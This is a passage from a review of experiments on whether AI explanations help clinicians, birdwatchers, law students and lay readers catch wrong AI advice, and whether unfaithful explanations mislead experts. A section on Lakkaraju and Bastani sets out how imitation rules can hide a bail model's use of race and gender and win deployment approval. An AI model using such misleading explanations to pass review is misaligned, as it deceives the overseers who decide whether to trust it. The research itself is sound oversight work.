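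Readers' ratings of the explanations are more direct evidence of what they noticed. Cabitza and colleagues collected such ratings from 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena, who interpreted 20 electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). For each recording, the readers saw a diagnosis and then an explanation of it. The diagnoses supposedly came from an AI system and were right 70% of the time. A cardiologist had actually written the explanations, and eight of the 20 were deliberately wrong or not fully relevant. Readers rated how understandable, appropriate and useful each explanation was, and were told that "appropriate" included being correct.

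Correct explanations got slightly higher ratings and changed more diagnoses than faulty ones, but neither difference was statistically significant. The difference in changed diagnoses was of medium size, so a larger study might well confirm it. Even so, the doctors barely distinguished correct explanations of a heart tracing from faulty ones, although the researchers had explicitly asked them to judge correctness.

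The residents rated the explanations more highly than the specialists did. Both groups began with similar trust in AI systems, but the residents' trust rose and ended higher than the specialists'. These differences may only mean that the specialists were more sceptical, not that they were better at spotting bad explanations.

Higher ratings were correlated with more changes of diagnosis. The correlation was clear for changes from wrong to right (0.52) and weaker for changes from right to wrong (0.39, not significant). Cabitza and colleagues named the white-box paradox, but this experiment gives it only modest support.

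### Heat maps and pictures

A heat map, unlike a written rationale, gives no reasons for a conclusion. In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists graded 15 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI system. They gave the right grade 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. One part of the experiment compared radiologists who saw only the suggestion with others who could also open a heat map, either alone or with a chart of features such as the shape and density of a mass. The groups' error rates did not differ significantly.

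The radiologists opened the heat maps in 83% of the cases where they could, so they had not simply ignored them. They looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%, which provides almost no evidence about charts. In just over half of all cases, they opened the heat map before the suggestion. A heat map opened first guides where the radiologist looks, but it can't do much to justify a grade the radiologist hasn't seen yet.

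Experience made no significant difference either, although Dratsch and colleagues' most experienced readers performed better than the others. That advantage came mainly from five readers with long experience. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues measured how recently and how often their participants read mammograms, and more than half read fewer than ten a week. With few very practiced readers, their study was poorly suited to detecting an effect of long practice.

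To try to change their attitudes, the experiment also showed the radiologists a video about the pitfalls of medical AI, its promise, or both. None of the videos significantly changed the results. Like Skitka's students, who underestimated their aid and still followed its wrong prompts, these radiologists had a general reason for doubt, but it did little to help them with particular cases.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues published an experiment in JAMA that used deliberately biased AI models. One model reported pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The participants were 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The biased models lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with heat maps as explanations. The difference between these two drops was small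 enough to be chance.

Those heat maps often highlighted parts of the X-ray with little bearing on the diagnosis, a sign that something was wrong with the model. The result is therefore discouraging in a different way from Xu and colleagues' experiment, where the reasons concealed what the network had done. An explanation that partly reveals a shortcut helps only if the reader recognizes the shortcut. These clinicians treat pneumonia but are not radiologists, and a radiologist who knew something about how networks go wrong might have done better.

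Explanations that resemble a specialist's own reasoning can raise trust without a matching gain in accuracy. Chanda and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system whose explanations agreed closely with those of dermatologists. Compared with AI without explanations, it increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses. Xu and colleagues report that the study found no significant difference in diagnostic performance. If so, dermatologists may relax their scrutiny of the system without better results to justify it.

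The later paper *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* did find a modest gain from explanations. Its 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with AI advice alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. With explanations, 34 of them improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. An average like this can hide extra errors on wrong advice if explanations help enough on right advice, as happened with the lay people judging moles.

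Expertise also seems to affect who gains from explanations of right advice. In a 2023 study by Gaube and colleagues, 223 physicians read chest X-rays with advice that was always correct and, for some X-rays, included a mark on the image. The marks helped physicians from other specialties considerably and radiologists less. This resembles the skin experiments, where written reasons added to lay people's gains from right advice but apparently not to physicians'. Because no advice was wrong, the study did not test whether marks accompanying wrong advice would mislead non-radiologists more.

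### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The following comparisons show what happened when people saw an explanation with wrong advice, compared with seeing the advice alone or with very little explanation:

| Readers and task | Explanation | Effect when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people choosing between mole and melanoma | Written reasons | 6.5 points more harm |
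| Primary care physicians naming a rash | Written reasons | No visible change, but few right answers to lose |
| Radiologists naming a diagnosis | Step-by-step rationale | Followed about as often |
| Radiologists naming a diagnosis | Ranked list of five | Followed more than twice as often |
| Radiologists grading mammograms | Heat map, with or without a chart | No significant change |
| Hospital clinicians with biased models | Heat map | 2.3 points less harm, not significant |

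Part of the difference between lay people and physicians comes from measuring accuracy. Most of the physicians did not have the right answer to begin with, so wrong advice could not make them less accurate. Spitzer and colleagues avoided this problem by counting how often the radiologist's diagnosis matched GPT-4's wrong one. Scored this way, Xu and colleagues' physicians might have looked much less resistant to wrong advice, or just as resistant. The published accuracy figures are consistent with either possibility.

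The format of an explanation matters more than whether there is one. Ranked lists and rationales were similar in length, at about 209 and 189 words, so length alone can't explain why radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis much more often when it was at the top of a list than when it came with a rationale. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options makes readers less likely to think of others. This can't fully explain the difference, because the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven cases where the top one was wrong. The order of the list also seems to have had a large influence. A rationale for a single diagnosis leaves the reader to think of alternatives, which an experienced radiologist can usually do.

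This may also be why written reasons misled lay people but had little effect on radiologists. Someone who knows several conditions that produce the same shadow can read a good argument for one and still consider the others. A person who has just learned the ABCDE rule can test the argument only against that rule, which GPT-4V's reasons were written to satisfy. If so, knowing the alternatives to a diagnosis protects people more than skill at judging explanations does.

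It also leaves open the prediction that explanations citing a specialist's own reasons would persuade specialists more than novices. None of these experiments found that a written rationale made specialists follow more wrong advice. But a proper test would keep the wrong diagnosis the same while varying how closely the rationale agreed with domain knowledge, and none of them did this.

The order of presentation is the least settled of the three. Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Their main evidence is that more participants were deferential when the AI's answer came first. The largest rise, 19.0 percentage points, was among physicians who saw written reasons. With about 19 physicians in each condition, that is three or four people, and the difference was not significant. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, for both physicians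 and lay people.

Spitzer and colleagues cite contrary research, in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians saw them before forming a hypothesis but did little afterward. Jackson and colleagues' review includes a similar result. Both findings can be true because early advice has more influence, which raises average accuracy when the system is better than the physician but lowers accuracy on the cases the system gets wrong. In Spitzer and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so a radiologist who always adopted its answers would have scored well on average while accepting all its errors.

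## Experts and novices in explanation studies outside medicine

Researchers outside medicine have used tasks that many people can do online, such as games, logic questions and identifying birds. This makes it easier to compare experts and novices on the same cases than in medicine, where few hospitals can spare hundreds of radiologists for an experiment. Some results suggest that explanations harm people who know the subject, while others suggest that knowledge protects them. Much of this apparent conflict comes from how researchers defined an expert.

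### The Diner's Dilemma

The study that people cite as proof that explanations harm experts is *I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019). In it, 529 online workers played the Diner's Dilemma, a game in which three diners repeatedly eat together and split the bill equally. Each orders either a cheap hotdog or an expensive lobster. A diner earns 20 points if all three order hotdogs and 13.33 if all three order lobster, but a diner who orders lobster while the other two order hotdogs earns 24. The other two diners were computer programs that tended to copy the player's previous order, so the player's best choice depended on how reliably they did so.

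Players could move the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended. Some also saw a bar chart of the points the Guru expected from each dish. The chart accurately reflected the Guru's calculation, so it was a faithful explanation, and any harm it caused didn't come from misreporting the Guru's reasons. In some versions the researchers added random errors to the Guru's estimates, and the chart made these errors easier to notice.

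Before playing, people rated their familiarity with the Diner's Dilemma and similar games. After some training rounds, they took an eleven-question test on the rules, the prices and what was best to order in various situations. During the second of three games, they estimated how often they and the other diners had cooperated. Schaffer and colleagues used these estimates to measure "situation awareness", or how well a player knew what was going on.

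Among the quarter of players who rated themselves most familiar with such games, those who saw the chart had lower awareness than those who didn't. Schaffer and colleagues describe this as automation bias. This would be worrying if these players had been experts.

People who rated themselves as more familiar tended to score lower on the test, with a correlation of −0.30. If both measures follow a bell curve, only about 40% of the more "familiar" half would have above-average scores, compared with 50% if familiarity and scores were unrelated. People who rated themselves highly also made slightly fewer optimal moves, while those who scored well on the test made slightly more and had better awareness. The chart's effect on awareness did not depend significantly on test scores, so the finding is about overconfidence.

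The chart also did not make the self-described veterans follow the Guru more. It affected only the least familiar quarter of players, who followed the advice about 40% of the time with the chart and about 30% without it. This probably did them no harm, because even the most error-prone Guru chose the best dish 60% of the time, compared with 59% for the players themselves. Schaffer and colleagues think the chart overloaded the overconfident players, leaving them less attention for the game. A long rationale could similarly take a radiologist's attention away from the film, even if it did not persuade her.

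The test also measured very modest expertise. One question asked what a hotdog costs, and a player with full marks had mainly understood the instructions. Schaffer and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Vicky Arnold and colleagues that included people with real experience. In that study, novices were much more likely to follow a system's recommendations, while experts first wanted a strong argument in the terms of their own field. This fits the prediction that agreement with domain knowledge persuades specialists, although we would also want an overseer to demand good arguments.

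### People who overestimate themselves

A more direct way to study overconfidence is to ask people how well they think they did. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, gave 249 people multiple-choice logic questions in batches of six. For each question, participants chose an answer, saw the AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The advice was right for four of the six questions in each batch. Afterwards, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct, and the researchers grouped participants by whether their estimate was too low, accurate or too high.

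| First batch of questions | Underestimated | Accurate | Overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers correct | 72% | 61% | 45% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 50% | 53% | 32% |
| Corrected a wrong first answer after right advice | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| Kept a right first answer after wrong advice | 67% | 41% | 27% |

He and colleagues conclude that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI. The third row fits this well. But in the last row, the same people usually gave up a right answer when the AI contradicted it, so they seem to have been bad at judging which advice to take, rather than simply unwilling to take any. The gap between 41% and 27% could be due to chance, and each person saw only two pieces of wrong advice.

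The way He and colleagues formed the groups also produces part of this pattern. They compared each person's estimate with that person's score on the same six questions, so a low score made someone more likely to be placed in the right-hand column. Someone who got all six right cannot have overestimated, and someone who was unlucky and got two right probably did.

Results from the second batch of questions suggest that luck affected scores on the first. Between the batches, some participants took a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. Afterwards, accuracy rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves and fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves. He and colleagues suspect that the tutorial gave the second group an illusion of superiority over the AI. But the two groups' scores would have moved closer together even without the tutorial, because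 good and bad luck seldom repeat. He and colleagues found no significant difference on the second batch between all participants who took the tutorial and all who didn't.

Some participants also saw explanations that highlighted the phrases most relevant to the AI's answer. These explanations made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, including among participants who overestimated their own knowledge, as the people who claimed to know invented financial terms did. There is no sign here that explanations made overconfident participants easier to mislead.

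### Skill at a different subject

Other researchers have tested participants' knowledge carefully, but not their knowledge of the task. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) gave 175 adults 22 questions on logic, mathematics and machine learning. The participants then had to say which of two similar animals, such as a leopard or a jaguar, was in a photograph, or which of two photographs showed more people. They sometimes saw a recommendation from a real image-recognition system, and half of these recommendations were wrong.

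People were right about 58.7% of the animals without recommendations, but only 21.9% when given a wrong recommendation. For the crowds, accuracy fell from 71.9% to 35.4%. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people follow wrong advice even on tasks they usually get right.

On the questions with wrong recommendations, unaided accuracy was 71.4% for crowds but only 58% for animals, where guessing would score 50%. If each participant either knew the answer or guessed, people would have known 43% of the crowds and 16% of the animals. They rejected 35% of the wrong recommendations about crowds and 22% of those about animals. On this rough model, people gave up some correct answers they knew about crowds, but most of the lost accuracy came from unsure people following the only advice they had. Following it was reasonable, because the system was right between 72% and 93% of the time in ordinary use.

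All the knowledge groups followed wrong recommendations, but the 19 people with the highest scores in both mathematics and machine learning did so least, and significantly less than three of the other four groups. They were not significantly better at the tasks themselves, so knowing about animals doesn't explain the difference. They may have had a better idea of how such systems fail.

This is somewhat at odds with the medical studies in Jackson and colleagues' review, where knowledge of AI had no benefit. One possible reason is that Suresh and colleagues gave participants information that a technical reader could use, in short videos describing the system's design, training data, past accuracy and confidence in its current answer. Overall, the videos made people follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong. But when a video showed that the system had nearly equal confidence in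 two animals, people who were stronger in mathematics tended to reject the wrong recommendation more often, and people who were weaker tended to accept it more often. Most of these differences were small enough to be due to chance, but if they are real, showing that a system is uncertain can increase trust among readers who don't understand the information.

Suresh and colleagues also asked people to rate their own knowledge of machine learning from 1 to 5. The ratings of people with low test scores were spread almost evenly across the five levels, and more people in this group claimed to be experts than in either of the higher-scoring groups. This shows that a self-rating can be badly wrong, but not how often, because the researchers deliberately recruited people with varied self-ratings and the low-scoring group was by far the largest. For the same reasons, self-ratings may not have been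 less accurate here than in the restaurant game, even though the result looks worse.

Education and familiarity with AI are also poor substitutes for domain skill. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) studied explanations written to make wrong answers convincing. The 205 participants, recruited online, trusted these almost as much as ordinary explanations of right answers. On a scale up to 7, people with less formal education trusted the misleading explanations only 0.19 points less than the ordinary ones, while those with a bachelor's or master's degree trusted them almost 0.6 points less. People who knew little about AI also tended to lower their trust less, but the study included too few complete beginners and experts in AI to establish that difference. None of the comparisons tested expertise in the subject of the question.

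The subject made a larger difference. On mathematics and logic questions, trust was about one point lower for misleading explanations than for honest ones, but on biological and medical questions it was 0.34 points higher. An attentive reader can find a broken step in a proof by following it, but someone without medical training may be unable to tell a false medical statement from a true one. A physician might have noticed the false statement, so domain expertise could matter most in the subjects where these participants did worst. However, Fan and colleagues measured trust, not decisions. They also compared misleading explanations of wrong answers with honest explanations of right ones, so the wrong answers themselves may have caused some of the suspicion.

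### Birdwatchers with tested skill

The best of these experiments for judging domain expertise is in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024). Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues first asked 136 people to identify six birds. Based on the results, they classed 83 as experts, who averaged 84%, and 53 as non-experts, who averaged 39%.

Each person then identified 12 more birds from photographs, first alone and again after seeing an AI system's answer with an explanation. The system was wrong about six of the 12. For about half of the participants, the explanation was a short description of the bird that mentioned, for example, a yellow belly and a grey head. The others saw the three photographs from the system's training data that matched the bird's photograph most closely, based on the system's image features.

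| | Correct alone | Correct after AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, descriptions | 48% | 57% |
| Experts, photographs | 46% | 55% |
| Non-experts, descriptions | 6% | 46% |
| Non-experts, photographs | 8% | 43% |

The system alone scored 50%. With its help, the experts scored higher than they or the system did alone, which is what organizations hope for when they put a person in charge of an AI system. The non-experts improved far more than the experts did, but they would have scored higher by copying all of the system's answers.

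Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it fitted the species the system named, even when that species was wrong. A wrong answer could therefore come with three photographs of the wrong species. When it did, experts who had started with the right answer kept it only 29% of the time. They kept it 57% of the time when at least two of the three photographs showed a species other than the one the system named.

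So people with tested skill were much more likely to abandon a right answer when the evidence for a wrong one looked consistent. This is the closest any of these studies comes to confirming that experts are vulnerable to explanations that agree with what they know. An experienced birdwatcher compares field marks across several pictures of a species, and three matching pictures prompt her to make that comparison.

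Nobody saw the system's answer without an explanation, so it is unclear whether the consistent photographs misled the experts or the mixed ones warned them. In one case the system mistook a Tennessee warbler for an orange-crowned warbler but showed three photographs of Tennessee warblers. An expert who had already answered "Tennessee warbler" had good reason to keep that answer.

The labels "correct" and "incorrect" are also easy to confuse with "faithful" and "unfaithful". The system selected the mixed photographs by the same calculation as the consistent ones, so they were no less faithful, and they showed that it could not clearly separate the species. Mixed photographs were often more useful to an overseer, but they also made people reject more right answers. Among people who had started with a wrong answer, they lowered the share who accepted the system's right answer by 26 percentage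 points for non-experts and 16 for experts, though the difference for experts could be due to chance.

Written descriptions had little effect of this kind. Experts kept their right answers about as often whether or not the description matched the species named. The descriptions were short and vague enough to fit several birds, so the experts may have learned to ignore them. A detailed rationale from a current language model might be harder for them to ignore. Adding words such as "definitely" or "might be" did not change how much anyone relied on the system.

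In both formats, experts were significantly more likely than non-experts to keep a right answer when the system was wrong. That supports the prediction about tested skill, but the comparison rests on few non-expert answers. Non-experts started with only 21 right answers out of 336 in the description group and 25 out of 300 in the photograph group. Since the system was wrong about half the birds, only about ten of those right answers in each group would have been followed by wrong advice. Morrison and colleagues found no significant difference between consistent and mixed photographs in how often non-experts kept a right answer, but a difference would have been hard to detect with so few cases. The experiment therefore shows that consistent photographs could sway experts, but not that they swayed experts more easily than non-experts.

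### Questions people can and cannot answer

A person's expertise also varies from one question to the next. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high school graduates difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, along with an AI system's answers, half of which were wrong. For each problem, participants said whether they knew the answer, might solve it with more time or couldn't solve it. They then judged whether the AI's answer was right.

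The study had five groups of 25 people. One group saw only the answer. The other four saw the answer and, respectively, the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, an argument for the answer, and arguments for and against it. The table gives the share of correct judgments.

| Participant's own rating | Answer only | Full reasoning | Summary | Argument in favor | For and against |
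|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I know the answer" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 76.9% | 61.5% |
| Might solve it | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 61.0% | 64.0% |
| Cannot solve it | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 51.2% | 56.7% |

Explanations helped people only with the problems they couldn't solve themselves. Lay people and physicians differed in a similar way in Xu and colleagues' skin experiments. The figures in the top row are the least certain because few people knew the answers. The 61.5%, for example, could be as few as 8 judgments out of 13. People who said they knew an answer had to write it down before they saw the AI's, and committing to it may have caused some of their resistance.

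In the study by Palod and colleagues, the full reasoning and the one-sided argument clearly made participants accept more right answers, about 75% instead of 60% with the bare answer. The paper also says that both explanations increased false trust, but its figures give little support for this. Participants accepted 54.2% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 54.0% with the full reasoning and 58.0% with the one-sided argument. Each condition had about 100 wrong answers, so the 4-point increase is about four extra acceptances. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with the arguments for and against, at 46.9%, but that is also a difference of only about seven judgments.

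The participants' ratings of the explanations are more troubling than their decisions, because participants favored the explanations with less claim to be true. Palod and colleagues asked them whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. Participants said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments and only 56.5% of the full reasoning texts. A different model had written the one-sided arguments after seeing the answer, so they could only be guesses at how the first model had reached it. The full reasoning may not have been faithful either, but it at least came from the model that answered.

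### Proposals with no right answer

Many overseers have to make judgments that nobody can mark as right or wrong, such as which project deserves money. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, ran a field experiment with MIT Solve, a program that supports ventures with social aims. The 228 people who screened proposals included 72 experts and 156 community screeners, though descriptions of the study sometimes imply that all of them were experienced judges.

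Participants screened 48 early-stage proposals alone, with an AI system's recommendations, or with recommendations and written rationales. Over 3,002 decisions, people with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Rationales increased this reliance, and people agreed more when a rationale was persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, though a rationale can have both qualities even when the recommendation is bad. People screened better with either kind of AI help than alone, but adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve their decisions further.

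A conference paper on the experiment, by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues (2024) under the same title, reports that rationales influenced subjective judgments at every level of expertise. This suggests that seniority may not protect reviewers from being influenced. It is weaker evidence that they were misled, because agreeing with the AI about a proposal's promise isn't necessarily an error. Domain expertise may also protect people less where their work gives them little feedback, as Kahneman and Klein's account implies, and reviewers seldom learn what a rejected proposal would have become.

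### Tested and self-rated expertise

Only Morrison and colleagues tested people's skill at the task that the AI performed, apart from Schaffer and colleagues' short quiz on the rules of a game. The word "expert" covers something different in almost every study:

| Study | What separated the groups | What follows for that kind of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Schaffer and colleagues | Self-rated familiarity | The overconfident lose track of the task, but do not follow advice more |
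| He and colleagues | Error in judging one's own score | The overconfident choose badly between their own answer and the AI's |
| Suresh and colleagues | Tested mathematics and machine learning | High scores in both may give some protection |
| Fan and colleagues | Education and familiarity with AI | Education goes with more caution, and the effect of AI knowledge is unclear |
| Morrison and colleagues | Tested skill at identifying birds | Skill protects, but consistent evidence for a wrong answer can overcome it |
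| Palod and colleagues | Self-rated ability on each problem | People who know the answer gain little from explanations |
| Lane and colleagues | Experts and community screeners | Rationales sway both |

Confusing self-rated skill with actual skill can reverse a result. Suppose skilled people accept 20% of wrong outputs and unskilled people accept 50%. Suppose also that self-ratings are as misleading as in the restaurant game, so that 40% of people who rate themselves highly are skilled, compared with 60% of those who don't. The high raters will then accept 38% of wrong outputs (0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 50) and the low raters 32%. A researcher who called the high raters experts would report that experts are easier to mislead, although skill cuts the error rate by more than half.

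Self-ratings can be informative. When Palod and colleagues' participants saw only the AI's answer, they judged it correctly 80% of the time on problems they said they knew and 47% of the time on problems they said they couldn't solve. "Can you answer this question?" is narrower than "Are you familiar with this kind of game?", and people can check their reply against what comes to mind. An organization without time to test its overseers would probably learn more by asking them whether they can solve particular cases, before they see the AI's answer, than by asking how expert they are.

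## Experiments that vary whether the explanation is faithful

Almost every experiment on AI advice varies whether the answer is right. That shows whether a radiologist can catch a wrong diagnosis, but not whether she can tell that the system's stated reason for a diagnosis is false. To test that, researchers have to vary whether the explanation is faithful and keep everything else the same. Few have done so, and apparently only one group has compared specialists with other people in such an experiment.

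### Doctors and students judging heat maps

*Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Han, Ektefaie and colleagues, 2023) asked 22 doctors and 22 computer science students to advise an imaginary company or regulator on image-recognition models. Participants first classified a picture themselves. They then saw a heat map of the areas that had supposedly influenced the model, with a score from 0 to 1 for how faithful the map was, and rated the model from −2 ("reject") to +2 ("recommend").

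In principle, such a score comes from making many small changes to the picture and counting how often a simple model built from the explanation gives the same output as the network. Here the researchers drew the heat maps in Adobe Illustrator and made up scores that were either very low, such as 0.05, or very high, such as 0.95. This let them show every combination of faithful or unfaithful explanation and right or wrong area. They told participants that each picture came from a different model and that all the models were 97% accurate.

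One task was to tell pneumonia from a collapsed lung on chest X-rays, which doctors know how to do and students generally don't. Another was to tell male from female monarch butterflies. The researchers taught the difference to the students but not the doctors, so the students were the more knowledgeable group on this task.

The table shows how much the average rating rose when the map highlighted the right area instead of the wrong one, and when the faithfulness score was high instead of low.

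| Readers and task | Right area, high score | Right area, low score | High score, right area | High score, wrong area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | *Gain from right area* | *Gain from right area* | *Gain from high score* | *Gain from high score* |
| Doctors, X-rays | 1.81 | 1.11 | 0.82 | 0.11 |
| Students, X-rays | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.09 |
| Taught students, butterflies | 1.50 | 1.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
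| Untaught doctors, butterflies | −0.10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

People who knew the subject gave much higher ratings when the map agreed with their knowledge, but agreement hardly affected the ratings of people who didn't know it. The same doctors and students swapped roles, so a general difference between the two groups can't explain this. After the researchers taught both groups to tell monarchs from viceroys, a similar species, both relied on whether the map agreed with what they knew and mostly ignored the score.

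A map with a score of 0.05 reveals almost nothing about the network, so the part of the lung it highlights shouldn't affect a careful reader's opinion of the model. But the doctors rated the model 1.11 points higher when the map highlighted the right part, about the difference between "neutral" and "mildly recommend". One doctor said afterwards that what mattered was "whether the model looked at the relevant anatomy", which an unfaithful map can't show.

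This is good evidence that an unfaithful explanation can persuade people with domain knowledge by agreeing with what they know. It is weaker evidence about expertise in the usual sense, because a short lesson on wing markings had nearly as large an effect as medical training. People who have just learned what to look for may be as vulnerable as specialists, and they are less able to catch a wrong answer.

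### How much of the headline survives

Han and colleagues conclude that lay people base their trust on faithfulness while experts base theirs on agreement. The evidence supports the claim about experts fairly well, but the claim about lay people doesn't hold for X-rays. A high score raised the students' ratings by at most 0.32 points, which could be due to chance. When the map highlighted the right area, the doctors responded to the score more than the students did, by 0.82 points. The p-value for that result, 0.0026, would be significant in a single test but isn't after the paper's correction for 36 tests.

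The untaught doctors did respond to the score on butterflies, but they rated a model 0.80 points higher when the map of the wrong area was faithful. A good overseer would have rated it lower, because a faithful map of the wrong area shows that the model relies on something irrelevant. Faithfulness helps only readers who can also judge the reason, and these doctors couldn't see that the area was wrong, so they seem to have treated the score as a mark of the model's quality.

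The direct comparison between doctors and students matters most for judging who is easier to mislead, and it is also less clear than the headline result. The paper reports that doctors rated the model 0.91 points higher than students did when unfaithful X-ray maps highlighted the right area, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15).

The 0.91 may itself be a mistake. For faithful maps of the right area, the doctors' average was 0.90 points above the students'. When the score went from high to low, the doctors' average fell by 0.82 points and the students' by 0.32, so the gap should have shrunk by 0.50, to about 0.40. A gap of 0.40 would also fit the p-value better, since the other three gaps between the groups on X-rays were 0.55 to 0.90 points and all had p-values below 0.002. This calculation assumes the same participants appear in both sets of figures, which the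 paper doesn't make clear.

The paper also gives its significance threshold as 0.0001, but 0.05 divided by 36 is about 0.0014. The results it marks as significant fit the correct threshold, so this looks like a misprint that changes no conclusion. The test statistics for the doctors' two agreement effects on X-rays, 5.78 and 4.5, are identical to those for one group on the monarch and viceroy task, although the effects are different sizes. This looks like a copying error, and it makes the exact significance of the central result uncertain, though an effect of 1.81 points on a scale four points wide is still large.

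The description of who counted as a lay person can't be quite right either. The paper says the analysis kept only lay people who classified all four pictures wrongly. Someone guessing would have a 1 in 16 chance of doing that, but 20 of the 22 doctors remained as lay people in the butterfly analysis, and 18 of the 22 students in the X-ray analysis. The researchers more likely removed those who got all four right. The X-ray analysis also left out five of the 22 doctors, apparently because they misclassified at least one film. The doctors came from an eye and ear hospital as well as a radiology department, so "expert" here means someone with a medical degree who classified all four films correctly.

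Two features of the experiment limit what it implies for oversight. Participants judged whether to recommend a model, not whether to accept an output, so the experiment didn't measure any of the three ways of being misled that involve wrong outputs. They also saw a faithfulness score, which real overseers lack. Without the score, a doctor can't tell whether a map that highlights the right area is faithful, so the 0.82-point increase in caution that a low score produced would presumably disappear.

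### Reasons written to please

An explanation can also score highly for matching a model's outputs while hiding what the model uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) demonstrated this in *How do I fool you?* with bail decisions, in which American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. They asked 47 law students which facts a model should and shouldn't use to predict whether a defendant would flee or reoffend. The students most wanted the model to ignore race and gender and to consider previous jail time and failures to appear in court.

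The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. It used race and gender and ignored the two facts that the students wanted. They also wrote three sets of rules that imitated its predictions at least 97% of the time. Of the 47 students, 41 took part in the main test, and each saw either the real rules or one of the imitations:

| What the law students saw | Match with the model's predictions | Would trust the model enough to deploy it |
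|---|---|---|
| The model's real rules | 100% | 9.1% |
| Imitation with race, gender and the two wanted facts | 98.9% | 10% |
| Imitation with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Imitation with only the two wanted facts | 98.2% | 88% |

The imitations work because facts about people are correlated. Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof uses the extreme case where two features always have the same value. If the model uses one and the explanation cites the other, their predictions match perfectly, so comparing outputs on ordinary cases can't reveal the difference. In the pneumonia example, if every film with the metal token also had a shadow in the lung, a rule about shadows would reproduce the predictions of a network that used only the token. Changing one feature without the other, for instance by swapping the token, would distinguish the rule from the network.

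The researchers had warned participants that the rules described correlations, not causes, but the warning evidently didn't stop most of them from trusting a model whose real rules they would have rejected. With about ten people per version, the difference between 9% and 88% is far too large to be chance. The difference between 70% and 88% is only one or two people, so there is little evidence that adding the wanted facts mattered once race and gender were removed.

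Lakkaraju and Bastani call their participants domain experts, but 31 of the 47 claimed only some familiarity with bail decisions, and nobody tested their knowledge. The experiment had no comparison group without legal training, and such people might have responded in the same way, since most people know that a court shouldn't judge defendants by race. The experiment shows that people with some legal knowledge can be misled by an explanation designed around their expectations, but not whether that knowledge made them easier to mislead.

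A small follow-up had more encouraging results. Six of the law students could query the model's behavior, for example by asking how it treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted the model. They used their legal knowledge to decide what to ask, and the tool gave them an answer they couldn't have found by reading the original explanation more carefully. Six people are too few to show how well querying works.

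### Dermatologists and reasons like their own

If specialists trust explanations that agree with their knowledge, their trust should rise with the number of reasons they share with the system. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* tested this with 116 clinicians. Chanda and colleagues didn't vary faithfulness. Their system looked for recognized features of melanoma, such as irregular blood vessels, and diagnosed melanoma when it found at least two. The features it named therefore determined its diagnosis, although it remained unknown how the network recognized each feature.

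Before seeing any AI output, clinicians chose the features that justified their own diagnosis. The researchers compared each clinician's features with the system's and measured overlap as twice the number of shared features divided by the combined length of the two lists. If a clinician named three features and the system two, with one in common, the overlap was 2 ÷ 5, or 0.4. The average overlap was 0.27, compared with 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same picture, so the system agreed with clinicians about as much as they agreed with each other.

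Overlap had little to do with trust. When clinician and system made the same diagnosis, the correlation between overlap and trust was 0.087. It was 0.23 for melanomas and −0.1 for harmless moles, where the system's most common explanation was that the mole was a "melanoma simulator", a reason many clinicians didn't accept. Trust depended far more on whether the system's diagnosis matched the clinician's own. The average trust rating was 7.55 when it did and 4.80 when it didn't.

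This weakens the case that familiar reasons easily sway specialists, though it doesn't contradict Han and colleagues. Their heat maps highlighted either a clearly right area or a clearly wrong one, and little else varied. Real explanations mostly differ from a doctor's own as a competent colleague's would, and a specialist may not treat a different but sensible reason as a warning. The 1.81-point effect that Han and colleagues found is therefore probably close to the largest that agreement with a doctor's own reasoning could produce.

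Chanda and colleagues also report that clinicians agreed with the system's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time when they saw only the diagnosis and 67.9% when they also saw the explanation. The explanation's effect was 4.8 points (95% interval −1.2 to 10.9). An explanation that accurately names the features behind a wrong diagnosis may still make that diagnosis more convincing.

### Readers without special training

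Nobody seems to have repeated Han and colleagues' comparison using a new group of specialists. The other experiments on faithfulness mostly used lay readers, but they help show whether anyone can detect an unfaithful explanation by reading it.

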